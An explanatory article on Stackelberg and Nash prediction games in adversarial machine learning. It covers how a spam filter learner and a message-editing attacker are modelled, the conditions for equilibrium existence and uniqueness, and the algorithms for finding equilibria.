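# Stackelberg prediction games between learners and attackers who manipulate data

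## The game between a learner and an attacker who rewrites the data

A Stackelberg prediction game is a mathematical model of a contest between a learner and an attacker. The learner chooses a rule for making predictions, such as a spam filter. The attacker observes the rule and then changes the data to get the predictions it wants. The name comes from an economic model of a market in which one firm, the leader, sets its output first and the other firms, the followers, adjust to it. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied the idea to machine learning, with email spam as their running example.

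Suppose an email provider trains a filter on a few thousand old messages, each labelled as spam or legitimate, and then deploys it. Spam senders usually design a template, which a network of hijacked computers fills in and sends out. A sender whose messages stop arriving can edit the template, dropping a telltale word or adding a few harmless ones, and try again until the messages get through.

Most learning algorithms assume that training data and future data come from the same probability distribution. Let $p(x,y)$ be the distribution of messages $x$ and labels $y$ at training time, and $p'(x,y)$ their distribution after deployment. The provider's error rate on old messages estimates the error under $p$. Once the sender edits the template, messages arrive from $p'$, and the old estimate no longer applies. Small edits can raise the error considerably. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios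 Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) tested a standard spam filter on a public collection of messages, adding to the spam a single word that is common in legitimate mail. Accuracy fell from 0.886 to 0.761, and the share of spam that the filter missed rose from 0.19 to 0.50.

Some learning methods handle data that drifts for reasons unrelated to the filter. They do not solve this problem because $p'$ depends on the filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification*, the paper that opened this line of research, that such methods let the distribution change over time but not as a function of the classifier. The wider field of performative prediction studies any model whose deployment changes the data it meets. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the Stackelberg game as the special case in which the change is a follower's optimal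 reply.

### Players, actions and costs

In Brückner and Scheffer's formulation, the learner starts with a sample $D$ of $n$ past messages $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, where $+1$ means spam and $-1$ means legitimate. A feature map $\phi$ turns each message into a list of numbers, for example a one or a zero for each word in the vocabulary. The learner chooses a vector of weights $w$, which gives each message the score $f_w(x)=w^{\top}\phi(x)$. The filter blocks messages whose score is positive.

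The attacker's action is the change from $p$ to $p'$. Neither player can compute costs on distributions that nobody knows, so the model represents the change by its effect on the sample. Each $x_i$ becomes an altered message $x_i'$, the labels stay as they were (rewording an advertisement does not make it legitimate), and the result is an altered sample $D'$. The learner's cost is a weighted loss plus a penalty on its weights:

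$$C_L(w,D')=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i^{L}\,\ell_L\big(f_w(x_i'),y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The loss $\ell_L$ measures how badly the score fits the true label. The factors $c_i^{L}$ weight each error by its importance, because blocking a business letter can harm a provider far more than delivering one more advertisement. The last term favours simple rules, which reduces overfitting.

The attacker's cost is a loss of its own plus a transformation cost, the price of moving messages away from their original form:

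$$C_A(w,D')=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i^{A}\,\ell_A\big(f_w(x_i'),y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_A}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\|\phi(x_i')-\phi(x_i)\|^2 .$$

The second term penalizes editing, because a spammer gains nothing from delivering a message too garbled to sell anything. The number $\rho_A$ sets the strength of this penalty. In one of Brückner and Scheffer's experiments, the model's attacker added about 15 words to each spam message and deleted about 18 when $\rho_A$ was 4. At $\rho_A=1024$, it made fewer than two changes per message.

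The learner's and attacker's cost functions need not be opposites. Brückner and Scheffer observe that a fraudster's profit from stolen account details is not the inverse of an email provider's aim, which is to catch nearly all spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail. An error that harms the provider may bring the fraudster no profit. Their "attacker" also represents all senders combined, including honest ones, who want legitimate messages delivered just as the recipients do. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, by Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, gives an example without spam, in which applicants for health insurance misreport their details to get a lower quote. Each applicant wants a particular prediction and is not trying to maximize the insurer's errors.

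### Rewriting future data and poisoning the training set

The learner holds the clean sample $D$ and works out the altered sample $D'$ by predicting how the attacker would change messages like those in $D$. $D'$ therefore stands in for future data, which do not exist yet. Brückner and Scheffer warn that $D'$ "must not be mistaken for test data", since the real test messages arrive only after both players have acted.

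Stackelberg prediction games in Brückner and Scheffer's sense describe evasion, not data poisoning. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates the two by the stage at which they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples so that training produces a faulty model. In evasion, the attacker modifies the samples that an already trained model receives in use. Bishop and colleagues state explicitly that their learner trains on a small set of unmodified examples, obtained through a reliable but costly check, and that the manipulation happens at test time.

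Some later papers blur the distinction between altering the training data and altering the data a trained model receives. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, motivate their work with training data that an adversary has altered, but then adopt the formulas of Bishop and colleagues, in which the training data are clean. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, write of a provider who "manipulates training data after observing the learner's model". Taken literally, this requires the model to exist before the data used to train it. Their algorithms are unaffected because the equations are the same, but a practitioner could choose the wrong defense. Checking every training example protects against poisoning, which happens before the learner trains,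 but not against a spammer who edits next week's messages.

### Four solution concepts and one table

Each player's cost depends on what the other does, so no choice of $w$ is best in itself. Game theory defines a good choice in several ways, and the small example below, with invented numbers, shows how they differ. The learner picks a strict or a lenient filter, and the attacker leaves its messages alone or rewrites them. Each cell gives the learner's cost and then the attacker's, and each player wants to minimize its own.

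| | Attacker leaves messages alone | Attacker rewrites messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict filter** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Lenient filter** | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |

The strict filter stops all plain spam but also blocks some legitimate mail, which gives the learner a loss of 1. Some rewritten spam gets past it and adds 2 to that loss. The lenient filter lets everything through. Recipients recognise plain spam and delete it, so the learner loses 2, but they open rewritten spam, so the learner loses 4. The attacker loses 4 if no spam arrives, 2 if some arrives and 1 if all of it does, plus a transformation cost of 1 whenever it rewrites.

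A **best response** is a choice that minimises a player's own cost given the other player's choice. For the attacker,

$$B(w)=\arg\min_{D'} C_A(w,D').$$

The attacker's best response is to rewrite the messages if the filter is strict, since 3 is less than 4, and to leave them alone if it is lenient, since 1 is less than 2. The learner's best response is the strict filter whether or not the attacker rewrites the messages.

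In a **zero-sum game** one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, so $C_A(w,D')=-C_L(w,D')$ for every pair of choices. The game in the table is not zero-sum, because moving from the top right cell to the bottom left makes both players better off. A learner who nevertheless treats the attacker as a pure opponent looks only at its own costs and plays the minimax strategy, $\min_w\max_{D'}C_L(w,D')$. Its worst-case cost is 3 with the strict filter and 4 with the lenient one, so it picks the strict filter. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, consider minimax overly pessimistic when the costs are not truly opposed, because the learner prepares for damage that the attacker has no reason to do.

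A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other:

$$w^*\in\arg\min_w C_L(w,D^*),\qquad D^*\in\arg\min_{D'}C_A(w^*,D').$$

Nash equilibrium is the usual concept when both players move at once and neither sees the other's choice. A cell in the table is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching alone. At strict and unaltered, the attacker would switch to rewriting. At lenient and unaltered, the learner would switch to the strict filter and cut its cost from 2 to 1. At lenient and rewritten, each player would gain by switching. The only equilibrium is therefore strict and rewritten, at a cost of 3 to each player. Other games can have several equilibria or, if the players can't randomise their choices, none.

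A **Stackelberg equilibrium** is the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will answer with a best response, together with that response. A commitment here means a filter that the learner fixes first and the attacker can observe. When the best response is unique,

$$w^*\in\arg\min_w C_L\big(w,B(w)\big),\qquad D^*=B(w^*),$$

and when the attacker has several equally good responses the learner must also assume something about which one it will pick. The method is backward induction, which starts from the last move. If the learner commits to the strict filter, the attacker rewrites and the learner pays 3. If it commits to the lenient filter, the attacker leaves its messages alone and the learner pays 2. The learner therefore commits to the lenient filter. Once the plain spam is coming in, it would like to switch to the strict filter and pay only 1, but the low cost exists only because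 the attacker has seen a filter that stays as it is. Vorobeychik (2016), in *Adversarial AI*, takes this order of moves from physical security, where a defender first allocates its protection and an attacker then responds, and argues that it suits adversarial machine learning equally well.

Brückner and Scheffer also mention earlier models that reverse the roles, so that the attacker leads and announces how the data will change. The learner then only has to fit a model to the announced data. This makes the calculation easy, but it is rather implausible that an attacker would announce its changes.

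### The classifier of Dalvi and colleagues

Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model is a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains utility from correct decisions and loses it through errors. The adversary gains utility when spam passes as legitimate and loses it for each feature it changes. The researchers found a special case in which Nash equilibria are tractable, but in general the number of available strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They also thought it highly unrealistic to assume that a real opponent plays optimally. They therefore chose a sequence of moves closer to what happens in practice, rather than either of the two equilibria above.

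The game begins with a naive Bayes filter, which the learner trains on untouched data. For each word, the filter computes the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds these values over the message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. The attacker knows the filter completely (an assumption that Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon called unrealistic) and assumes that it makes no allowance for attacks. For each blocked message, the attacker looks for the cheapest set of edits that brings the sum below the threshold. If those edits cost less than a delivered message earns, the attacker sends the edited version $A(x)$. Otherwise it sends the message unchanged.

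The learner then answers. It knows how the attacker edits, so it can recompute how likely a spam message is to arrive in the form $x'$:

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam}).$$

The sum runs over all original spam messages that the attacker would turn into $x'$. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same, because the attacker cannot change it. A message with just enough innocent words to fall below the old threshold now looks suspicious, because edited spam collects just below that threshold.

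Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With no attack, naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages. When an attacker could add up to 20 words per message, it missed all 481. The adapted classifier missed 93 of the attacked messages and blocked no legitimate mail, whereas naive Bayes had blocked two legitimate messages. They explain that the adapted classifier no longer needs to block legitimate messages that resemble the original spam, because spam seldom arrives unaltered under attack. When the attacker could only swap words for synonyms, adapting the classifier helped less, reducing missed messages from 408 to 164.

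The adapted classifier achieved these impressive numbers against one particular attack, whose edits had been optimised against the original naive Bayes filter. An attacker who had seen the adapted classifier would have chosen different edits. Rios Insua and colleagues call the scheme "forward myopic" because each side responds to the opponent's last move without considering the next one.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, with the attacker fitting a new naive Bayes model to the current classifier's decisions in each round. The adapted classifier did better than plain naive Bayes throughout, but its utility kept alternating between two values. Words that the attacker adds as padding become signs of spam, so the attacker stops using them. Once they disappear from spam, they indicate legitimate email again, and the attacker goes back to using them.

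If such an exchange settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, because each side is then playing a best response to the other. In the table above, this happens immediately. A learner who expects unaltered messages picks the strict filter, the attacker rewrites, and the strict filter is again the learner's best response, at a cost of 3. Wei and colleagues describe their game in words as a loop of retraining, which would end in the same cell, although their formula defines the Stackelberg equilibrium. The learner never reaches the lenient filter by replying to the attacker, because that filter is not a best response to anything the attacker does. To find it, the learner has to work out the attacker's reply to each filter before deploying one.

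## The simultaneous-move view: neither side sees the other's choice

Predicting the attacker's reply to each filter makes sense only if the attacker will see the filter. Email providers and credit card companies do not publish full descriptions of their defenses, so Brückner and colleagues call the assumption of a fully informed attacker "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality". They model the contest as a static game, in which each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. The players can choose at different times. A spammer who writes next month's template without seeing the filter is in the same position as one who writes it while the provider is still training it.

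In the table of strict and lenient filters, the learner has no reason to choose the lenient filter when the attacker cannot see that choice, because the attacker then has no reason to hold back.

If the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, each player can calculate it and expect the other to play it, so neither needs to see the other's choice. The calculation takes a lot of knowledge, and Brückner and colleagues assume that both players know both cost functions and both sets of available actions. An attacker who also had the learner's training sample could compute the equilibrium filter without seeing it. In this model, however, the attacker cannot react if the learner deploys a different filter.

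Brückner and colleagues recommend the Stackelberg model instead of the simultaneous-move model when the attacker can find out about the filter before acting. When the learner can add each new attack to its training data and retrain, they recommend treating the contest as a repeated static game.

### When an equilibrium exists

In a pure equilibrium, neither player randomises. Brückner and colleagues prove that a prediction game has at least one pure equilibrium if three conditions hold. First, both players' losses are convex in the score (their graphs never bend downwards) and have continuous second derivatives. Second, the penalty on the learner's weights and the attacker's transformation cost are strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Third, each player's set of possible actions is non-empty, convex and compact. A convex set contains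 every point on the line between any two of its members, and a compact set is bounded and includes its boundary.

When the altered messages are fixed, the score $w^{\top}\phi(x_i')$ is linear in $w$, so the learner's loss is convex in $w$, and adding the penalty makes the cost strictly convex. The attacker's cost is also strictly convex when $w$ is fixed. Compactness ensures that each player can reach a minimum, and strict convexity makes that minimum unique. Each player therefore has exactly one best response, which varies continuously with the opponent's choice. Mapping each pair of choices to the pair of best responses gives a continuous map from a convex, compact set into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map has at least one fixed point, which is a Nash equilibrium.

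Real messages violate the convexity condition, because a message either contains a word or does not. So Brückner and colleagues let the model's attacker add or remove fractions of words. They expect this freedom to make the filter more defensive than it should be, but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

### Why several equilibria are a problem

Each player has one best response to any given choice, but there may be several pairs of choices that are best responses to each other. Here is an example, again with invented numbers. The sample is one spam message with one feature, a measure of its sales language, which starts at 100. The attacker changes it to $x'$, the learner chooses a weight $w$, and the costs are

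$$C_L=\log(1+e^{-wx'})+0.005\,w^2,\qquad C_A=\log(1+e^{wx'})+0.005\,(x'-100)^2 .$$

At one equilibrium, $w\approx1.93$ and $x'\approx0.04$. The heavy weight gives the attacker reason to remove almost all the sales language, and the learner needs a heavy weight to get any score from the little that remains. At another equilibrium, $w\approx0.13$ and $x'\approx87$. The light weight gives the attacker little reason to edit, and a light weight is enough for the learner because the sales language is still there. The table lists the learner's cost first, then the attacker's.

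| | Attacker strips the message ($x'\approx0.04$) | Attacker barely edits ($x'\approx87$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Heavy weight ($w\approx1.93$)** | 0.67, 51 | 0.02, 169 |
| **Light weight ($w\approx0.13$)** | 0.69, 51 | 0.00, 12 |

If the learner aims for the light-weight equilibrium and the attacker for the heavy-weight one, they end up in the bottom left cell, where both have far larger losses than in the bottom right. If they make the opposite mistake, the attacker's loss is 169. Brückner and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can cause both players arbitrarily large losses. In *Prediction Games*, Brückner (2012) therefore equates a "meaningful solution" of the simultaneous game with a unique Nash equilibrium.

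### Conditions for a unique equilibrium

Brückner and Scheffer claimed in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009) that the equilibrium is unique if the losses are convex and twice differentiable, the penalties are strictly convex, and the losses have opposite monotonicity. Opposite monotonicity means that, for any given label, one player's loss rises with the score while the other's falls. The example above meets all these conditions and has more than one equilibrium, so the claim is false as stated. Brückner and colleagues report that Kanzow found a flaw in the proof in 2010, and that he, Brückner and Scheffer then worked out a corrected theorem.

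Both proofs rely on a result that Rosen published in 1965. Write $x_i$ and $x_i'$ for the feature vectors of message $i$ before and after editing, and stack the gradient of each player's cost with respect to its own choice:

$$g(w,x')=\big(\nabla_w C_L,\; r_1\nabla_{x_1'}C_A,\;\dots,\; r_n\nabla_{x_n'}C_A\big).$$

The $r_i$ are positive weights, which leave the equilibria where they are. Now suppose that $u$ and $v$ are two different equilibria. At $u$, no player can lower its cost by moving towards $v$, so $g(u)\cdot(v-u)\ge0$. In the same way, $g(v)\cdot(u-v)\ge0$. Adding the two inequalities gives

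$$\big(g(u)-g(v)\big)\cdot(u-v)\le0 .$$

If this product is positive for every pair of different points, there is at most one equilibrium. This holds if the matrix $J$ of first derivatives of $g$ is positive definite everywhere, meaning that $q^{\top}Jq>0$ for every non-zero vector $q$. This is the step that needs smooth losses, because $J$ contains second derivatives of the costs.

The 2009 proof split $J$ into a sum and checked that the eigenvalues of the parts were positive. That would be enough for a symmetric matrix, but $J$ is not symmetric, because its rows come from two different cost functions. For example, if $J$ has rows $(1,4)$ and $(0,1)$, both of its eigenvalues equal 1, yet $q=(1,-1)$ gives $q^{\top}Jq=-2$. Adding its transpose gives a matrix with rows $(2,4)$ and $(4,2)$, which has an eigenvalue of $-2$ even though both parts have only positive eigenvalues.

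The corrected theorem keeps the conditions for existence and adds three more. One of them is equal curvature, $\ell_L''=\ell_A''$ at every score and label. Suppose that a small change in the weights alters the score of a message by $s$, and a small edit to the message alters it by $t$. With $r_i=c_i^L/c_i^A$, the curvature of the losses then adds a term to $q^{\top}Jq$ that is proportional to

$$(s+t)\,(\ell_L''\,s+\ell_A''\,t).$$

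If the curvatures differ, some $s$ and $t$ make this negative. If they are equal, it becomes $\ell''(s+t)^2$, which is nonnegative by convexity.

The next condition is strong enough regularisation:

$$\rho_L\rho_A>\frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_L\lambda_A}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i^Lc_i^A,\qquad \tau=\sup\tfrac12\,\big|\ell_L'+\ell_A'\big| .$$

Here $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_A$ are the smallest curvatures of the learner's penalty and of the transformation cost, before they are multiplied by $\rho_L$ and $\rho_A$. The slopes of the losses appear off the diagonal of $J$ and can make $q^{\top}Jq$ negative. The regularisation terms lie on the diagonal, and when the inequality holds they are large enough to outweigh the slopes. Opposite monotonicity still helps, because slopes of opposite sign partly cancel in $\tau$, but it is no longer enough.

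The last condition is that either the two players' cost factors are equal for every message, $c_i^L=c_i^A$, or the marginal cost of editing one message does not depend on the edits to others. Otherwise the weights $r_i$ could make the transformation cost lose its positive curvature. The squared distance between old and new messages always satisfies this condition.

Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature "a crucial restriction". It rules out many pairs of losses, but the players need not be pure opponents, since they can still weight the messages differently. Under the regularisation condition, the learner has to penalize large weights more heavily if the attacker can change messages easily, so that $\rho_A$ is small. This fits the intuition that a closely fitted filter will do badly when future messages differ greatly from the old ones.

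### Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine

The most direct loss would charge the learner 1 for each error and the attacker 1 for each blocked message. It jumps at a score of zero, so it is neither convex nor smooth. Nash logistic regression replaces it with the logistic loss:

$$\ell_L(z,y)=\log(1+e^{-yz}),\qquad \ell_A(z,y)=\log(1+e^{z}).$$

The attacker's loss ignores the label because every sender, honest or not, wants its messages to arrive. Let $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the probability of spam that logistic regression assigns to a message with score $z$. The attacker's loss has slope $\sigma(z)$, and the learner's loss has slope $\sigma(z)-1$ for spam and $\sigma(z)$ for legitimate mail. These slopes all have the same derivative, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so the two players' losses have equal curvature.

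Half the sum of the slopes is $\sigma(z)-\tfrac12$ for spam and $\sigma(z)$ for legitimate mail, and hence $\tau<1$. With the squared penalties, $\lambda_L=1$ and $\lambda_A=1/n$. A unique equilibrium therefore exists whenever

$$\rho_L\rho_A\ge n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i^Lc_i^A .$$

If every message has weight $1/n$, this reduces to $\rho_L\rho_A\ge1$. The example with two equilibria used the same losses but had $\rho_L\rho_A=0.0001$. Legitimate mail raises the bound to 1 because the two losses coincide on it, so their slopes add instead of cancelling. For the same reason, the 2009 theorem would not have covered Nash logistic regression even if its proof had been sound.

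When the equilibrium lies inside the action sets, both gradients are zero there, and this gives two equations:

$$x_i'=x_i-\frac{n\,c_i^A}{\rho_A}\,\sigma(w^{\top}x_i')\,w,\qquad w=\frac1{\rho_L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i^L\big(t_i-\sigma(w^{\top}x_i')\big)x_i',$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. In the equation on the left, the attacker shifts each message directly against the filter's weights, and shifts it further the more the message looks like spam. The equation on the right is ordinary regularised logistic regression on the shifted messages. At equilibrium, the learner has trained on exactly the edits that its own filter provokes. Legitimate mail barely moves, even though the model allows senders to edit it, because its $\sigma$ is close to zero. In one collection of provider email, the equilibrium attacker added 22.5 words to the average spam message and deleted 31.2, but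 added only 0.7 words to the average legitimate message and deleted 1.0.

The slope of the logistic loss is never exactly zero, so every training message contributes to the weights. An ordinary support vector machine avoids this with the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yz)$, which is zero for messages that the filter classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. Those messages then drop out of the solution. The hinge loss has a kink, however, and so lacks the second derivatives that the theorem needs. For the Nash support vector machine, Brückner and colleagues devised a "trigonometric loss" that bends smoothly over a band of width $2s$ around zero:

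$$\ell_t(z,y)=\begin{cases}-yz & \text{if } yz<-s,\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-yz}{2}-\dfrac{s}{\pi}\cos\!\Big(\dfrac{\pi yz}{2s}\Big) & \text{if } |yz|\le s,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } yz>s.\end{cases}$$

The learner uses $\ell_t(z,y)$ and the attacker uses $\ell_t(z,-1)$. The condition for uniqueness is the same as for Nash logistic regression, except that the inequality must be strict. The flat part of the loss also means that the attacker leaves a message with a score below $-s$ unchanged, because an edit would add a penalty without reducing the attacker's loss.

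### Finding the equilibrium

Having both players repeatedly switch to their best responses until nothing changes is an obvious way to look for an equilibrium, but it can fail even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose one player picks a number $a$ to minimize $a^2/4+ab$, and the other picks $b$ to minimize $b^2/4-ab$. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, and the best responses are $a=-2b$ and $b=2a$. If both players start at $(1,1)$ and respond at the same time, they move to $(-2,2)$ and then to $(-4,-4)$, doubling their distance from the equilibrium each time. Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game showed a similar overreaction, with padding words that came and went without settling.

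The inexact linesearch algorithm, which Brückner and Scheffer introduced in 2009 and later refined with Kanzow, moves only part of the way towards the best responses. It measures progress by how much the players could still save by switching alone. When all messages have equal weight, this quantity is

$$V(w,D')=\Big[C_L(w,D')-\min_{\bar w}C_L(\bar w,D')\Big]+\Big[C_A(w,D')-\min_{\bar D}C_A(w,\bar D)\Big].$$

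$V$ is never negative, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with any weights $w$ and the unaltered messages.
2. Compute the learner's best response $\bar w$ to the current messages. For Nash logistic regression, this means training a logistic regression on them.
3. Compute the attacker's best response to the current $w$, which means finding the cheapest edit for each message.
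4. Try moving both players all the way to their best responses. If $V$ does not fall by a required amount, try a fifth of the way, then a twenty-fifth, and so on.
5. Take the first step that passes and return to step 2. Stop once the weights and messages hardly change.

In the game with $a$ and $b$, the algorithm rejects the full step from $(1,1)$ because it quadruples $V$. A step one fifth as long leads to $(0.4,1.2)$ and lowers $V$ from 2.5 to 2. The conditions for uniqueness also guarantee that a short enough step towards the best responses always lowers $V$, so the search cannot get stuck before it reaches the equilibrium.

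This takes few rounds, but each round contains several complete optimisation problems. In Brückner and colleagues' tests, training took up to 150 times as long as with the corresponding ordinary method. They also propose an extragradient method, which needs only gradients. It makes a trial move, computes the gradients at the trial point, and then uses those gradients to move from the original point. Each round takes little computation, but the method often needed several thousand rounds, and the tests did not show which algorithm is faster.

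Brückner and colleagues used the two algorithms to check the uniqueness theorem. They drew 400 emails at a time, started the algorithms from different random points and compared the resulting filters. Whenever the regularisation condition held, the filters agreed to within numerical accuracy. They still agreed when $\rho_L\rho_A$ was a quarter of the required value, so the condition is somewhat stricter than necessary on these data. At larger violations, however, some runs failed to converge or moved towards different equilibria, so a learner cannot safely ignore the condition altogether.

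If the losses are exact opposites, $\ell_A=-\ell_L$, they cannot both be convex unless they are linear, and the theorem does not apply. Brückner and Scheffer showed in 2009 that in this case a unique equilibrium, if one exists, is the minimax solution for a joint cost, the learner's cost minus the attacker's transformation cost. This differs from planning for the worst case because the attacker's edits still incur the transformation cost.

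### What a learner must be able to count on

In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer, now arguing for the Stackelberg model, wrote that the Nash equilibrium is the learner's best choice if three conditions hold: the attacker is rational and also plays the equilibrium, the equilibrium is unique, and the attacker has no information about the filter. If any condition fails, they wrote, the learner "may be ill-advised to play the Nash equilibrium".

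Rationality here means that the attacker minimises its own cost. If an attacker instead accepts a loss in order to hurt the provider, the equilibrium strategy can leave the learner with a higher cost than the minimax strategy would. Ordinary spammers may not solve for an equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer expect them to follow rules of thumb from past experience and experiments with the filter. Brückner and colleagues admit that they cannot be sure real spammers play an equilibrium strategy, and for one of their tests they simulated an attacker who does.

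Uniqueness is the condition the learner can control most. If it knows $\rho_A$ and has chosen suitable losses, it can raise $\rho_L$ until the inequality holds, but a heavier penalty also limits how closely the filter can fit the data.

Even if the provider does not publish its filter, the attacker may still learn something about it. A spammer who can send test messages and see which ones arrive is probing the filter, so the two sides no longer move simultaneously.

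## The Stackelberg view: the learner commits and the attacker responds

If spammers can probe a deployed filter, the provider has reason to choose the filter that minimizes its loss after the spammers have responded. Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model assumes the extreme case, in which the attacker knows the weights $w$ exactly before editing any data.

The attacker has an easier task than in the simultaneous game, because it only has to minimise its own cost with $w$ fixed. The learner still relies on the attacker minimising a cost, and must know that cost.

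### The bilevel program and why it is hard

The learner's problem is

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{D'\in B(w)} C_L(w,D'),\qquad B(w)=\arg\min_{D'}C_A(w,D').$$

The maximum matters only if the attacker has several best responses, in which case the learner prepares for the worst of them. The learner's problem is a bilevel program because the attacker's minimisation is one of its constraints. The learner must solve the attacker's whole problem to evaluate a single filter. It must also know how the attacker's solution would change with a small change in the weights to improve that filter.

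In 1985 Jeroslow proved that bilevel programs are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so it is very unlikely that any algorithm solves all of them quickly. In the prediction game, most of the difficulty comes from limits on what the attacker can write. Suppose that a feature starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0, and that the attacker minimises $wx'+\tfrac12(x'-1)^2$. As $w$ grows from 0 to 1, the best response $x'=1-w$ falls steadily to 0, and it stays at 0 for larger $w$. The response has a kink at $w=1$, where the learner's objective may have no gradient. A filter that uses thousands of words can have such a kink for each word.

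The usual remedy is to replace the attacker's minimisation with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which generalise the zero-gradient condition for a minimum to problems with constraints. Brückner and Scheffer warn that the resulting methods may not reach even a local optimum and can handle only small problems.

### Each message moves along the weight vector

Brückner and Scheffer remove the kinks by letting the attacker choose any feature vector. They assume that the feature map $\phi$ is surjective, which means that every list of real numbers is the feature vector of some message. They also assume that the attacker's loss is convex with a continuous derivative in the score, and that the transformation cost is the squared distance.

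Write $x_i$ and $x_i'$ for the feature vectors before and after editing, as in the simultaneous game. The attacker's cost is a sum with one part for each message, so it can edit each message separately by minimising

$$c_i^A\,\ell_A(w^{\top}x_i',y_i)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\|x_i'-x_i\|^2 .$$

As in the simultaneous game, this cost has exactly one minimum, where the gradient is zero:

$$c_i^A\,\ell_A'(w^{\top}x_i',y_i)\,w+\frac{\rho_A}{n}(x_i'-x_i)=0 .$$

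Solving for the altered message gives

$$x_i'=x_i+\tau_i w,\qquad \tau_i=-\frac{n\,c_i^A}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'(w^{\top}x_i',y_i).$$

Every message moves along the weight vector $w$, and $\tau_i$ is negative when the attacker wants a lower score. The filter's decision depends only on the score, so moving a message at right angles to $w$ would add to the attacker's penalty without changing the score.

The number $\tau_i$ still appears on both sides, because the slope of the loss depends on the altered score. That score is $w^{\top}x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2$, and substituting it leaves one equation with one unknown for each message:

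$$\tau_i+\frac{n\,c_i^A}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'\big(w^{\top}x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\;y_i\big)=0 .$$

The slope of a convex function never falls, so the left side rises steadily with $\tau_i$ and equals zero exactly once. In Theorem 1 of their 2011 paper, Brückner and Scheffer put these equations in place of the attacker's minimisation. The learner then solves

$$\min_{w,\,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i^L\,\ell_L\big(w^{\top}x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\;y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2$$

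subject to the $n$ equations, and any solution gives a Stackelberg equilibrium. Several messages may share the same feature vector, which leaves the attacker with several best responses. These ties do not matter to the learner, because all of the tied messages get the same score.

The theorem makes the problem much smaller. One of Brückner and Scheffer's email collections has 541,713 features, so an attack on 400 training messages is a list of about 217 million numbers, which the substitution reduces to 400. The learner can also shrink its own part by writing the weights as a combination of the training messages, $w=\sum_i\alpha_i\phi(x_i)$. All scores and the length of $w$ then depend only on a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two messages. The learner searches over $2n$ numbers and needs the features themselves only to write out the altered messages.

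Real email violates the assumption of an unrestricted feature space. As in the simultaneous game, the model's attacker can change fractions of words, and in Theorem 1 it can also make a word's value negative.

Theorem 1 also concerns an exact solution of the new problem, which the learner may not find because the problem is not convex in $w$ and the $\tau_i$ together. Brückner and Scheffer propose sequential quadratic programming, a standard method that solves a series of simpler problems with quadratic objectives and linear constraints. If $\ell_L$ has two continuous derivatives and $\ell_A$ has three, the method can reach a point that satisfies the KKT conditions. They call this a locally optimal solution, but a point can satisfy the conditions without being a local minimum, and a local minimum can be worse than the best filter. The learner can start the method from several points and keep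 the best result, but it cannot tell whether that result is the equilibrium.

### Worst-case, linear and logistic attackers

The learner still has to decide what the attacker's loss is. Brückner and Scheffer work out three possibilities.

Under the worst-case loss, $\ell_A=-\ell_L$ and $c_i^A=c_i^L$, so the attacker tries to maximise the learner's loss. Opposite losses break the convexity condition here too, so Theorem 1 does not apply. The two levels merge for a different reason, namely that the learner minimises the same loss that the attacker maximises. Brückner and Scheffer replace the penalty on editing with a fixed budget for each message. Suppose that the attacker can move every $x_i$ by a distance $r$ in any direction and that the learner uses the hinge loss. The most harmful edit shifts the score by $r\|w\|$ towards the wrong side, so the learner minimises

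$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i^L\max\big(0,\;1-y_iw^{\top}x_i+r\|w\|\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

This is convex in $w$, so the learner can find the global minimum. It is a case of the support vector machine for invariances, which Teo, Globerson and colleagues introduced in *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007). If $r\|w\|=0.5$, spam must score at least 1.5 and legitimate mail at most $-1.5$ to avoid any loss. Legitimate mail needs the wider margin because the model unrealistically assumes that legitimate messages are also disguised as spam.

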